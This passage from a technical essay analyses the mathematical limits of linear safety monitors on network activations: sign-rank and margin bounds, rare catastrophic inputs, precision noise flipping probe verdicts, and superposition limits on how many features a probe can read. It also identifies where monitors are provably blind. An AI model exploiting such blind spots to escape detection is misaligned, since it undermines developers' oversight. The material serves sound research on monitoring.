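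This theorem gives the √(n/log n) bound for half-spaces with a margin. But even a single entry is a block, so the method can't give more than a bound logarithmic in the size of the table. As of May 2026, no one had proved a bound that grows as a power of n for any explicit n by n table when errors are allowed.

### Rare catastrophic inputs

An overall error rate is a poor measure of how well a monitor handles rare inputs. If one conversation in 100,000 is catastrophic, a monitor that never flags anything has an error rate of 0.001% and misses every catastrophe.

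Approximate sign-rank gives some protection, because its error rate ε must also hold when half the distribution's weight is on catastrophic conversations and half is on harmless ones. The miss rate and the false-alarm rate then add up to at most 2ε. With ε = 1%, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2%. In a million conversations from ordinary use, 10 of them catastrophic, that would mean about 20,000 false alarms.

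The same distribution shows how crude the low-dimensional monitors for capability and intent are. Never flagging is now wrong half the time, so the monitor has to use one of the other two rules. Both catch every conversation that combines capability with intent, and the better one flags at most half of the harmless conversations. That could work as a first filter before a check that takes more computation, but not for making the final decision.

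The weights may also depend on the distribution, so a developer would need to know which catastrophic inputs to expect, because weights that suit one distribution can miss every catastrophic input in another. A randomly drawn monitor catches each catastrophic input with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the distribution. But once a developer has drawn one monitor and keeps using it, it isn't guaranteed to catch any particular input.

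The exact limits apply again when the monitor must have a much lower error rate. If a layer with 4,096 coordinates can't represent a family of properties exactly, then for some property in the family and some mix of inputs, no linear monitor can keep both its miss rate and its false-alarm rate below 0.024%. When one conversation in 100,000 is catastrophic, a false-alarm rate of 0.024% means about 24 false alarms for every real case. If a developer needs fewer false alarms than that and almost no misses, allowing mistakes no longer reduces the number of dimensions required.

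## What do noise and finite precision add to the limits?

Sign-rank counts any separation, however small, and some of the lowest-dimensional arrangements, such as the parabola for secret triggers, need far more precision than a network has. A real monitor needs a margin, meaning that its scores must clear the threshold by more than noise in the activations can shift them. This requirement makes the limits stricter for parities. When only a few properties are active at once, a good margin takes surprisingly few dimensions.

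### How large can the margin be?

Suppose the weight vectors and activations all have length one but can have any number of dimensions. The margin of a table is the largest m for which some choice of these vectors gives every score the right sign and an absolute value of at least m. Theorists call this number, or in some papers its reciprocal, the margin complexity of the table. If a disturbance moves an activation by less than m, no monitor's answer changes, because with weights of length one the score changes by at most the distance the activation moves.

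Forster's cap on the average absolute score also limits the margin, because the margin can't exceed that average. For the table of all parities of b attributes, the cap is 2^(−b/2).

Forster's bound on dimension did not rule out reading every parity of 24 attributes from 4,096 coordinates, but the average score is then at most 0.00024. If rounding shifts each activation by 1% of its length in a random direction, a typical score moves by about 0.01/√4096, or 0.00016. For monitors with a threshold of 0, this would flip at least 6% of the answers on average, even in the best conceivable arrangement.

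Communication complexity measures the same thing with a quantity called discrepancy. Each cell of the table is given a weight, and the weights add up to 1. A block consists of the cells where some chosen set of properties meets some chosen set of inputs. Its imbalance is the difference between the total weight of its +1 cells and that of its −1 cells. The discrepancy is the largest imbalance of any block, under the weighting that makes this maximum as small as possible. Linial and Shraibman proved in 2009 that margin and discrepancy agree to within a factor of 8.

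If the discrepancy is δ, the minimax theorem provides a random mix of signed blocks that predicts every cell with an average advantage of at least δ. Turning each block into a coordinate gives an arrangement with margin at least δ. Conversely, if the margin is m, the weighted sum of correct sign times score is at least m under every weighting. By Grothendieck's inequality, some choice of signs can replace the vectors and reduce this sum by a factor of less than 1.79. These signs, one per property and one per input, divide the table into four blocks, so some block has an imbalance of at least m/(4 × 1.79), which is more than m/8.

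In the two-party game, when Alice and Bob share random coin flips and must be right three times in four, the number of bits they need depends on the margin m. Göös and colleagues give a lower bound of order log(1/m) bits and an upper bound of order 1/m². To achieve the upper bound, Alice and Bob use the shared coin flips to pick a random hyperplane through the origin, and Alice tells Bob which side her activation is on. Bob's weight vector lies on the same side slightly more than half the time if the score is positive, and slightly less if it is negative. About 1/m² repetitions are enough for Bob to detect the difference.

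### Two active properties out of a million

Suppose at most k of n properties are active in any one input. Alon, Frankl and Rödl showed in 1985 that 2k + 1 coordinates, counting the threshold as one, are enough for any n. The construction is the same one used for prompts with several candidate triggers. Each property gets a number, the powers of that number are its monitor's weights, and the activation holds a polynomial's coefficients. If n is at least 2k + 1, fewer coordinates are not enough. Among any 2k + 1 properties, every on-off pattern or its opposite has at most k properties on, so one of the two occurs in some input, and the argument used to bound sign-rank by VC dimension applies.

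*Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) shows that this construction guarantees a margin of about (2n)^(−2k) when the numbers are spaced evenly between −1 and 1. For k = 2 and a million properties, that is about 4 × 10^−26. The actual margin is somewhat larger, but not by enough to matter. If the second and fourth properties are active, the polynomial has to cross zero four times within a few millionths of a unit, and the third property's score is about 5 × 10^−25. Even with only ten properties, the same pair leaves a margin of just 0.0004.

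At the other extreme, each property gets its own coordinate, and one more coordinate serves as the threshold. The margin is then 1/(2√k + 1), or 0.26 for k = 2.

No arrangement can do much better. Suppose we attach random plus and minus signs to the weight vectors of any k properties and add them up. The cross terms cancel on average, so the squared length of the sum averages k, and some choice of signs gives a length of at most √k. For some input, the active properties among these k are exactly those with a plus sign. Its activation scores at least m on each signed vector, and so at least km on their sum. A score can't exceed the length of the sum, so km ≤ √k and m is at most 1/√k. Bangachev and colleagues sharpen this to about 1/(2√k) for large k by weighting the cells in the spectral bound.

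Between the two extremes, random weights work well. Each of the million properties gets a vector of 1,382 entries, each set at random to +1/√1382 or −1/√1382. By Hoeffding's inequality, some choice of signs keeps the inner products of all 500 billion pairs of vectors between −0.2 and 0.2. The activation is the sum of the two active properties' vectors, scaled to length one. The active properties score at least 0.63 and all others at most 0.32, so a threshold of 0.47 separates them.

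| Arrangement (k = 2, a million properties) | Coordinates | Margin | Bits per coordinate that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers of a number | 5 | 5 × 10^−25 | 84 |
| Random directions | 1,383 | at least 0.1 | 6 |
| One coordinate per property | 1,000,001 | 0.26 | 5 |

The last column uses a result from Bangachev and colleagues that rounding every vector to one of (1 + 8/m)^d standard vectors keeps at least half the margin. Networks often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps 8 significant bits. This precision is more than enough for the random arrangement but far too low for the five-coordinate one.

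### Why k log(n/k) dimensions are enough

For larger k, adding up the active properties' vectors uses more coordinates than necessary. An inactive property's score can accumulate up to k small overlaps, and keeping their total small takes order k² log n coordinates. Bangachev and colleagues reduced this to order k log n, while keeping nearly the best possible margin, by choosing the activations less directly.

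The proof starts from an arrangement with the best margin achievable in any number of dimensions. For a given input, it reverses the weight vector of every inactive property. An activation with margin m exists exactly when every weighted average of the resulting vectors has length at least m. The shortest such average, scaled to length one, is the activation. Any projection of the weight vectors to fewer dimensions therefore works if it doesn't shorten any of these averages by much.

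By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a random projection nearly preserves the lengths of the vectors in any finite list, using a number of dimensions that grows with the logarithm of the number of vectors. There are infinitely many weighted averages, but by a lemma of Maurey, each is within 1/√T of a plain average of T vectors from the set, with repeats allowed. When m is about 1/(2√k), a T of order k makes this error small compared with m. There are at most (2n)^T plain averages across all inputs, and the logarithm of this number is of order k log n.

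After the projection, every average still has length close to m, so a suitable activation exists for every input and the activations themselves don't need to be projected. The proof of an earlier theorem by Ben-David, Eiron and Simon projected them too, which made the list much longer and gave order k² log n.

The result describes a growth rate, and the constants in its proof are very large. For two active properties out of a million, they give a requirement of more than ten million coordinates to keep half the margin, even though a million and one coordinates are enough to keep all of it. The 1,383 random directions do far better in this case.

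A separate construction from compressed sensing (the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements) reaches a margin of order 1/√k with order k log(n/k) coordinates. Bangachev and colleagues proved that no arrangement needs substantially fewer. For some constant C and n at least 3k,

$$d \ge \frac{C\,k\log(n/k)}{\log\left(1 + \frac{2}{m\sqrt{k}}\right)}$$

The proof is a packing argument. There are at least (n/4s)^(s/2) groups of s = k/8 properties such that any two groups share fewer than half their members. For each group, some choice of signs makes the signed sum of its weight vectors no longer than √s. The difference between two of these sums involves at most k properties, so by the argument about averages it is at least ms long. The sums therefore all lie in a ball of radius √s and are at least ms apart, but a ball in too few dimensions can't contain that many points at that spacing.

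When the margin m is of order 1/√k, the denominator is a constant. It grows only slowly as m shrinks, so accepting a modestly smaller margin saves few coordinates. Order k² coordinates are enough for a margin that shrinks as a fixed power of 1/n, but this saves coordinates only when k is smaller than log n. The best trade-off between these cases and the 2k + 1 construction is unknown.

### When training fails, is dimension to blame?

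The experiments behind this theory come from vector search, where a system turns each document and query into a vector and returns the documents with the highest scores. A query corresponds to a monitor's weights, and a document corresponds to an activation. If every set of k documents is the right answer to some query, the table is the one just discussed with its rows and columns swapped, which changes neither rank nor margin.

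Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, tested how many documents d-dimensional embeddings can represent when every pair of documents must be the top two results for some query (k = 2). They optimized the query and document vectors directly, without a language model, so that a model's limits couldn't affect the result. They added documents until training no longer got every query right. The largest solvable collection had 10 documents in 4 dimensions, 120 in 20 and 626 in 45. A cubic curve fits the results with r² = 0.999. Extrapolated to 4,096 dimensions, it gives 250 million documents, from which they concluded that even the largest embeddings can't represent every pair at web scale.

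The calculation with random directions contradicts this. With 4,096 coordinates, including the threshold, it covers every pair from more than 10^17 documents with a margin above 0.1. The curve describes well what one training method achieved, but extending it ninety-fold does not show what the space can hold.

Weller and colleagues used the InfoNCE loss, which compares each query's relevant documents with all the documents at once, and needed 29 dimensions for 240 documents. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with a sigmoid loss, which treats every pair of query and document as a separate yes-or-no question. The sigmoid loss needed close to the theoretical minimum of 5 dimensions, almost regardless of the number of documents, and produced larger margins than InfoNCE did in the same number of dimensions.

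They trace the difference to what each loss rewards. InfoNCE, in the form they analyse, takes the logarithm of each relevant document's share of the total exponentiated score. Two relevant documents can't both have a share of one, so the loss can't reach zero, and it penalises any difference between their scores even though the task doesn't require equal scores. The formula that Weller and colleagues print adds the two shares before taking the logarithm. That version can approach zero when only one of the two documents scores well, so it also rewards something other than a correct answer. If the total sigmoid loss is below log 2, every pair is on the right side of the threshold.

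A failed training run is therefore weak evidence that a layer has too few dimensions. A successful run proves that there are enough, but only a lower bound such as Forster's can prove that there are too few. This caution applies mainly to training networks, which learn weights and activations together. It doesn't apply to fitting one linear probe to fixed activations, because that problem is convex.

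Weller and colleagues also built a dataset called LIMIT from short descriptions of what people like. It has 1,000 queries of the form "who likes X?", each with two right answers. In the small version, with 46 descriptions, the best embedding model used 4,096 dimensions and returned 54% of the right answers in its top two. In the full version, with 50,000 descriptions, no embedding model returned 20% of them in its top hundred.

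Dimension is an unlikely cause here too. Directly trained vectors handled all pairs of 46 documents in 12 dimensions. When the researchers trained a model on the test queries themselves, 32 dimensions were enough to put 98% of the right answers in the top ten out of 50,000 documents. Training on similar queries about other things hardly helped. Existing models did score higher when they used more of their coordinates, but truncating a finished embedding also discards whatever the model stored in the dropped coordinates. The results on the small version of LIMIT look more like a failure to learn a general arrangement, and Weller and colleagues suspect other architectural weaknesses.

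### How far do activations move in practice?

The same prompt doesn't always produce the same activations. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. On graphics processors, that order can depend on how many prompts run together in a batch. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured the effect on 768 probes for sentiment and spam in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

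In bfloat16, changing only the batch size typically moved an activation by about 1% of its length. In float16, which keeps three more significant bits, the shift was about eight times smaller, as expected from rounding. At the end of the prompt, 0.14% of probe verdicts changed in bfloat16 and 0.018% in float16. In 32-bit arithmetic, none of 201,960 verdicts changed.

A 1% shift can flip a verdict only if the score, with all vectors scaled to length one, is within about 0.01 of the threshold. Few of these inputs were that close. The models' choice of next token was much more sensitive to the same bfloat16 disturbance and changed for 2.1% of prompts, because that choice depends on which of about a hundred thousand scores is highest, and the top two are often nearly tied.

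Those changed tokens matter for monitors that read a model's output as it is generated. By the twentieth token, changing the batch size had changed the text in a quarter of the bfloat16 cases. Across all the comparisons Khatri made at that point, 12.9% of verdicts changed where the text had diverged, compared with 0.15% where it hadn't. Although 2.8% of verdicts flipped overall, accuracy changed by only 0.31 percentage points because new errors and new correct verdicts nearly cancelled out.

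Sentiment and spam are easy to classify, so these probes had wide margins. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive, because they work on harder inputs with smaller margins and must keep false alarms rare. The tests also used batches of at most 16 prompts, smaller than a busy service would use.

### Does a fixed margin force a fixed dimension?

Spending limits have a small sign-rank but a margin that shrinks as the table grows. Some N by N tables of sign-rank 3 have even smaller margins, as small as a power of 1/N. Harms and Zamaraev proved that a family of tables with sign-rank at most 3 keeps its margins above a fixed positive bound exactly when it doesn't contain arbitrarily large copies of the spending-limit table.

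They also point out that a family can have a low sign-rank and a good margin even if no single arrangement has both. For example, exact matching has sign-rank 3, and its margin is about 1/3 with one coordinate per candidate, but the lower bound above shows that a three-dimensional arrangement can't keep that margin as the number of candidates grows.

Linial, Mendelson, Schechtman and Shraibman raised the converse question in 2007, whether a margin m that stays fixed as the table grows forces the sign-rank to stay fixed too. Random projection shows that the sign-rank of an N by N table is at most of order log(N)/m², so the question is whether the logarithm is necessary. In the two-party game, a counterexample would be a problem that the parties can solve with a constant number of bits when they share coins and the error rate is bounded, but that needs a growing number of bits when their coins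 are private and any advantage over guessing is enough.

Several groups conjectured that such a problem exists, and their main candidate was the family of problems about whether two inputs differ in exactly k attributes. Göös and colleagues proved that this family has constant sign-rank, which ruled it out along with every problem built from it by a fixed number of yes-or-no combinations. The only remaining candidates they knew of were a class of tables due to Sherstov and Storozhenko. *Communication complexity of point-line incidences over the reals* (2026) added a fixed-margin family based on which points lie on which lines, but its sign-rank is also constant.

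The answer is known when some cells of the table may stay blank, as in the easier version of the near-match task. Suppose the monitor must flag anything that differs from the reference in at most 10% of n attributes and pass anything that differs in at least 90%. Using the reference as the weights gives a margin of 0.8 for any n, but the bounds of Frick and colleagues show that the task needs about n/5 dimensions, or about 2,000 for 10,000 attributes. This doesn't settle the question for complete tables, because no way of filling in the blanks keeps the margin fixed as n grows.

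For complete tables, the question appears to be still open as of December 2026. The answer matters little for monitoring in practice, because the logarithm in the upper limit already keeps the sign-rank low. At a fixed margin, going from a million inputs and properties to a trillion of each only doubles that limit.

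## How many features can linear monitors read from one layer?

When at most k of n properties are active, order k log(n/k) dimensions can give every monitor a margin close to the best possible. This result assumes that the network can arrange its activations in any way and that each score only has to fall on the right side of a threshold. Interpretability researchers usually make the more specific assumption that a network adds up one fixed vector for each active feature, and some uses of a monitor need the score itself to be accurate. Either requirement can increase the number of dimensions needed, sometimes enormously.

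### Scores that must be accurate

Suppose a developer wants a score near 1 when a property holds and near 0 when it doesn't, perhaps because a later calculation will use it. The relevant quantity is then approximate rank. *The Approximate Rank of a Matrix and its Algorithmic Applications* (Alon, Lee and colleagues, 2013) defines the ε-rank of a matrix as the lowest rank of any matrix that matches it to within ε in every entry. If each monitor applies a linear function to the same d coordinates and adds its own constant, the table of scores has rank at most d + 1. If every score is also within ε of the correct value, d must be at least the ε-rank of the table of correct values, minus one.

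Lists of forbidden tools show how many more coordinates accurate scores can require than correct flags. With n tools, n coordinates are enough for correct flags, because each monitor can count the listed tools that the agent has used. But the count can be far from the correct score, because an agent that has used 40 listed tools scores 40 instead of 1. If t is the count and the allowed error is 1/3, the rescaled score (1 + t)/3 is accurate enough only for t from 0 to 3. No straight line works for every t from 0 to 4. The score must be at most 1/3 at t = 0 and at least 2/3 at t = 1, so it reaches at least 5/3 at t = 4, above the limit of 4/3.

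The score has to jump once and then stay flat, which a polynomial in t can do if its degree is high enough. Chebyshev polynomials stay within fixed bounds on an interval and grow very fast outside it, so a quadratic can handle counts up to 9 and a cubic up to 21. Degree 15 is enough for 500 tools, but expanding that polynomial takes one coordinate for every group of up to 15 tools, or about 2 × 10^28 in total.

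Other arrangements can use fewer of these, but the number still grows exponentially in √n. *Classical lower bounds from quantum upper bounds* (Ben-David, Bouland and colleagues, 2018) gives a new proof of Razborov's result that the logarithm of the approximate rank is at least of order √n. This logarithm is also a lower bound on how many quantum bits two parties must exchange, and Aaronson and Ambainis found a protocol for this problem that uses only order √n, so the logarithm is at most of that order too. The approximate rank is therefore 2^Θ(√n), while the sign-rank is n + 1.

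Accuracy matters most when someone combines scores. If a capability score and an intent score are each within 0.2 of 0 or 1, their sum is at least 1.6 when both properties hold and at most 1.4 otherwise, so a threshold of 1.5 detects the conjunction. Scores that are only accurate enough to flag each property correctly don't guarantee this. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, prove that two features can each be linearly separable while no added layer of neurons makes their conjunction separable, because the margins may be arbitrarily small.

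### One feature at a time

The simplest table has m features with one monitor each, and every input has exactly one active feature. The correct scores form the identity matrix, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. Two coordinates are enough for correct flags, as with secret triggers, but exact scores need m coordinates. Scores with a small error need a number in between.

A short argument gives part of the answer. For any square matrix,

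$$\operatorname{rank} \ge \frac{(\text{sum of the diagonal entries})^2}{\text{sum of the squares of all entries}}$$

This holds because the diagonal sum is at most the sum of the singular values, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds that sum by √rank times the square root of the denominator. If there are a million features, and each monitor scores 1 on its own feature and at most 0.1 in absolute value on every other, then the squared scores in each row add up to at most about 10,001, so the rank is at least 100.

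This bound never exceeds 1/ε², however many features there are. Noga Alon found a way to make it grow with m by raising every entry of the matrix to a power, a method he surveys in *Perturbed identity matrices have high rank*. Cubing leaves the 1s unchanged and shrinks 0.1 to 0.001, so the squares in each row now add up to less than 2, and the cubed matrix has rank at least 500,000. If each entry of the original matrix is a sum of d products, its cube expands into d(d + 1)(d + 2)/6 kinds of term, so the cubed matrix has at most that rank. This limit must be at least 500,000, so d must be at least 144.

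For errors between 1/√m and ½, Alon's bound is

$$\operatorname{rank} \ge c\,\frac{\log m}{\varepsilon^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)}$$

for some constant c. With much smaller errors the saving disappears. *New Hardness Results for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (2025) recalls that the rank is the full m if no off-diagonal entry exceeds 1/m.

Random vectors nearly match Alon's bound, with on the order of (log m)/ε² coordinates. The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of coordinates, as long as only one feature is active at a time.

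### Features stored as sums

In practice many features are active at once. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, model this case by separating two claims that researchers often treat as equivalent. The first is linear representation, which concerns how the network writes features into a layer. Each feature i has a fixed representation vector a_i, and the activation for an input x is

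$$f(x) = \sum_i z_i(x)\,a_i$$

where z_i(x) is the value of feature i. The second claim is linear accessibility, which concerns reading. Each feature also has a probe vector b_i, and the weighted sum b_i · f(x) is within ε of z_i(x) for every input.

A layer that represents more features than it has coordinates is said to hold them in superposition, an idea that *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) made prominent. Linear monitors can sometimes read three features from two coordinates. Suppose the features' representation vectors have length one and point 120 degrees apart, and each monitor uses its own feature's vector as its weights. If one feature is active, its monitor scores 1 and the others score −½. If two are active, their monitors score ½ and the third scores −1. If none is active, all three score 0. A threshold of ¼ gives the right answer for every feature in all these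 cases. But if all three features are active, their vectors cancel and the activation is the same as when none is active, so no detector can tell these two cases apart.

The unwanted contributions of −½ are called interference. In general, feature j adds z_j(b_i · a_j) to the score for feature i. A good monitor therefore needs a probe vector that is nearly perpendicular to the other features' representation vectors. The representation vectors need not be perpendicular to each other. For example, (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart, but the probes (1, −1) and (0, 1) read the two features with no interference.

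Garg and colleagues show how far this can go. In a simple version of their construction, we start with nearly perpendicular vectors of length one and use each as both the representation and the probe vector for one feature. Then we add two coordinates. Every representation vector gets a 3 in the first and a 0 in the second, and every probe vector gets a 0 and a 3. No score changes, because the new coordinates contribute nothing to b_i · a_j. Yet any two representation vectors now have a cosine of about 0.9, and each has a cosine of only 0.1 with its own probe. A monitor that used a representation vector as its weights would score 10 on its own feature and about 9 on every other. (If all the vectors must have length close to 1, this can't happen, and each feature's two vectors must nearly coincide.)

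So the angles between features' representation vectors are weak evidence about whether linear monitors can tell the features apart.

### Why k active features cost about k² dimensions

Suppose at most k of the m features are active in any input, with values between −1 and 1. Up to constants that depend on ε, Garg and colleagues prove that linear accessibility requires

$$d \ge \frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{m}{k}$$

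and that d = k² log m is enough.

The upper bound comes from random vectors. If the interference between any two features is below μ = ε/k, then k active features together shift a score by less than ε. Vectors with random entries of ±1/√d achieve this for every pair, with probability at least 1 − δ, when

$$d = \frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(2\ln m - \ln\delta\right)$$

Such vectors exist as long as the probability is above zero, so δ can be close to 1. For a million features and an error of 0.5, the construction uses about 5,530 dimensions at k = 5 and 22,100 at k = 10. These sizes suffice, but a better arrangement might need far fewer.

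The lower bound uses the table with entries b_i · a_j, which has rank at most d and diagonal entries close to 1. The aim is to find a row i with 2k off-diagonal entries larger than ε/k in absolute value. At least k of these entries have the same sign, so an input that activates the corresponding k features at full strength shifts the score for feature i by more than ε.

Applied to the whole table, Alon's bound guarantees only one large entry, so Garg and colleagues apply it to many smaller tables. If d is below the stated limit, every group of r = m/(4k + 1) features contains a pair in which one interferes with the other by more than ε/k. With a million features and k = 10, r is about 24,400.

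The features can be treated as points in a graph, with a line between each such pair. Any r points include at least two joined by a line, so by Turán's theorem the graph has at least m²/(2r) − m/2 lines. (The number of lines is smallest when the points are divided into r − 1 clusters of nearly equal size and all the points within each cluster are connected.) Each line stands for at least one large entry, so some row contains at least m/(2r) − ½ = 2k large entries. *On the structure of low-rank matrices that approximate the identity matrix* (2024) uses a similar graph argument to show that such matrices must have many sizeable off-diagonal entries.

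The theorem holds when m is larger than 5k³/ε². It doesn't specify its constants, but the inequality for rank gives explicit, if weak, numbers. Suppose that features are either 0 or 1 and that every score must be within 0.5. After we scale each row so that its diagonal entry is 1, the interference from any k features must add up to less than 1 in absolute value. Fewer than k positive entries in the row can then exceed 1/k, and the squares of those that do add up to less than 1. The same goes for the negative entries. The squares in each row therefore add up to less than 3 + m/k², so

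$$d \ge \frac{m}{3 + m/k^2}$$

which is close to k² when m is large. If we first raise the entries to a suitable power, as Alon did, the bounds for a million features become 45 dimensions at k = 5 and 139 at k = 10. The true requirement at k = 10 could lie anywhere between 139 and about 22,100.

The same inequality applies to low-rank monitors, because the projection of a sum is the sum of the projections. If up to five features are active, low-rank monitors with 20 directions can't score more than 300 features to within 0.5.

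Like the sign-rank limit, this limit applies to the features as a whole and doesn't imply that monitors must miss any particular one. For example, a network could reserve one coordinate for each of a hundred safety-relevant features and set those coordinates to zero in every other feature's vector. The other features would then never interfere with the monitors for those hundred.

### Would a threshold be cheaper?

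Garg and colleagues prove that requiring a monitor only to flag a feature correctly, rather than score it accurately, hardly reduces the number of dimensions needed. Linear monitors still need on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions when features are yes-or-no, each monitor may have its own threshold, and k is below √m.

The proof needs only small changes. We again scale each row so that the diagonal entry is 1. An input with no active features scores 0 and must not be flagged, while an input with only feature i active scores 1 and must be flagged, so the threshold lies between 0 and 1. When there are too few dimensions, some row i has k entries of the same sign and size about 1/k. If they are positive, activating those features without feature i raises the score above the threshold. If they are negative, activating them together with feature i lowers the score to zero or below.

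This is consistent with the earlier result that 2k + 1 coordinates, counting the threshold, are enough for correct flags with any number of features, because the network stores the features differently in the two cases. The polynomial coefficients in the earlier arrangement are not a sum of fixed vectors, so the activation for each combination of features can be set separately. When a network stores features as sums, m fixed vectors determine the activations for all combinations.

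Passing the score through an activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, doesn't help either, so a single artificial neuron can read no more from a layer than a linear monitor can. If an increasing function of the score is positive exactly when the feature is active, then the score is higher on every input with the feature than on any input without it, and some threshold on the score alone would detect the feature.

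### Unlucky combinations and typical ones

These results require monitors to be right on every combination of k features. The k² comes from combinations in which all the interference has the same sign, so that k contributions of size μ add up to kμ. In a typical combination, positive and negative contributions partly cancel. With random vectors in d dimensions, each contribution has size around 1/√d and the total is around √(k/d), so d must grow in proportion to k to keep the total small.

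Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, makes this precise. For any one set of at most k features, chosen before the random vectors are drawn, all m scores are within ε of the right values with probability at least 1 − δ if

$$d \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}$$

(This is the version without noise in the activations.) For a million features and an error of 0.5, the different guarantees compare as follows:

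| Active features | Necessary for every combination | Sufficient for every combination | Sufficient for one combination, with 99% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45 | 5,530 | 765 |
| 10 | 139 | 22,100 | 1,530 |

It follows that, with 1,530 dimensions, some fixed choice of vectors works for at least 99% of all combinations of ten features.

In real text, though, features don't combine at random, and training doesn't choose their vectors independently of those combinations. Features that often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can end up with similar vectors, which raises both scores when both features are present. Vompa notes that this doesn't help with an unusual combination such as "Christmas in July". Unusual combinations may be the important ones for a monitor. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) counts a feature as linearly recoverable if a linear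 decoder explains at least a fraction 1 − ε of its variance (R²). A feature can meet that standard even if the decoder is badly wrong on rare inputs.

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) analysed 40 published matrices of vectors from trained models, with 4.5 to 85 times as many vectors as coordinates. Of these, 24 came from sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a long learned list, called a dictionary. Every matrix contains a feature that no linear monitor can read without error once enough features can be active together. Depending on the matrix, 13 to 45 active features are enough, and fewer may be. For random vectors of the same shape, failure is guaranteed only with 4 to 40 more active features.

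Some of these dictionaries use 64 active features per activation, well above the number at which a linear monitor must fail on some combination of features. The largest dictionary, for the small language model Pythia-160m, has 65,536 vectors in 768 coordinates. For that shape, the explicit bound above rules out scores within 0.5 once 29 features can be active, however the vectors are arranged. But these are worst cases, and the combinations that cause a monitor to fail may never occur in real text.

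Averages are more forgiving, and can also mislead. The same inequality for rank implies that the mean squared interference between two features, relative to a score of 1 on a monitor's own feature, is at least

$$\frac{m-d}{d(m-1)}$$

Borobia and colleagues found that random vectors reach this minimum almost exactly, while the published matrices exceed it by 0.6% to 20%. Autoencoders trained in the same way on a randomly initialised copy of a model came within 0.7% of it in all ten layers tested, so the excess seems to come from what the model learned. However, a layer that repeats the same set of perpendicular vectors several times also reaches the minimum exactly, even though no detector could distinguish features that share a vector.

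### Is the storage or the readout to blame?

The factor of k² arises only when the network stores features as sums and the monitor reads them linearly. Dropping either condition reduces the requirement to roughly k.

| How the network stores features | How the monitor reads them | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| As sums | Linearly | between order (k²/log k) log(m/k) and order k² log m |
| As sums | With a nonlinear algorithm | order k log(m/k) |
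| In any way | Linearly, with a margin of order 1/√k | order k log(m/k) (inferred) |

The second row is a classical result of compressed sensing, which Garg and colleagues use for comparison. Of all the lists of feature values that would add up to the observed activation, the algorithm picks the one with the smallest total absolute value. In the example with three vectors 120 degrees apart, the activation (1, 0) could come from the first feature having value 1 or from the other two each having value −1. The totals are 1 and 2, so the algorithm picks the first option. With suitable vectors in on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions, it exactly recovers every list with at most k nonzero values.

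Garg and colleagues leave open when linear readout is possible in networks that don't store features as sums. The third row is an inference from Bangachev and colleagues' optimal-margin theorem for vector search, which lets the activation for each combination of features be chosen separately.

That theorem guarantees only a margin, which is weaker than an accurate score. But a standard duality argument suggests that accurate scores need no more than order (k/ε²) log(m/k) dimensions. The argument concerns the lists of multipliers, one per monitor, that make the monitors' weight vectors add up to zero. If no such list puts more than a share ε of its total absolute size on any k features, then every combination of k features has an activation that gives all the monitors scores within ε of the correct values. Compressed sensing theory guarantees that random weight vectors in that many dimensions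 meet this condition. This bound is also an inference, since Garg and colleagues prove none for this case.

To benefit, the network would have to set its activation according to the whole combination of active features, instead of simply adding a vector for each feature it detects. In a small experiment with 1,024 features in 128 dimensions, Vompa used gradient descent to adjust the strength of each feature before adding the vectors, to separate the scores of active and inactive features as widely as possible. Linear readout identified the active features better from these adjusted sums than from ordinary ones. Successive layers of a language model could in principle make similar adjustments, but Vompa calls the connection to real language models speculative.

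## Which monitors escape the limits, and at what cost?

The sign-rank limits apply when a monitor takes one weighted sum of an activation and the network has fixed that activation before anyone chooses a property to look for. A monitor escapes the limits if either condition doesn't hold. Retraining a linear monitor for each new property doesn't escape them, even with unlimited data, because the definition of sign-rank already allows separate weights and a separate threshold for every property, chosen with full knowledge of the activations.

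### Letting the network compute the answer

A linear monitor can easily detect a property if the network has already computed it and represented the result along one direction. For a parity of 25 attributes, this takes 25 neurons. Neuron k turns on when at least k of the attributes hold, and the next layer adds the outputs of the odd-numbered neurons and subtracts those of the even-numbered ones. With three attributes present, the total is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and with four it is 0.

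The sign-rank bound still holds for the family as a whole, so linear monitors on 4,096 coordinates can read at most 16.8 million parities. But the bound can only prevent monitors from reading properties that the network hasn't made linear by that layer, and the network's computation determines which properties those are.

Conjunctions take far fewer neurons to compute than parities when few features are active at once. Hänni and colleagues show how one layer can compute the AND of every pair of features without using one neuron per pair, which would take about 50 million neurons for 10,000 features. In their design, each neuron receives a random subset of the features with weight 1 and subtracts 1 from the total, so it turns on only when at least two features in its subset are active. To detect a particular pair, a linear monitor averages all the neurons that receive both features. All of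 these neurons are on when both features are active, but otherwise only a few are, because a subset rarely contains enough other active features.

For a fixed number of active features and a fixed error, the number of neurons grows only as a power of log m. If the layer's inputs are themselves in superposition, about m^(2/3) neurons are enough, up to logarithmic factors. These are growth rates, so we can't work out from them how many neurons a real network would need.

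So many conjunctions can fit because few features are active at once. If at most ten features are active, at most 45 pairs are active, and the earlier construction for sparse properties needs only 91 coordinates to flag every pair correctly.

The drawback is that the developer depends on what the network happens to compute. Training doesn't specifically favor computing a safety property that doesn't help with the network's task.

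### Joining two monitors

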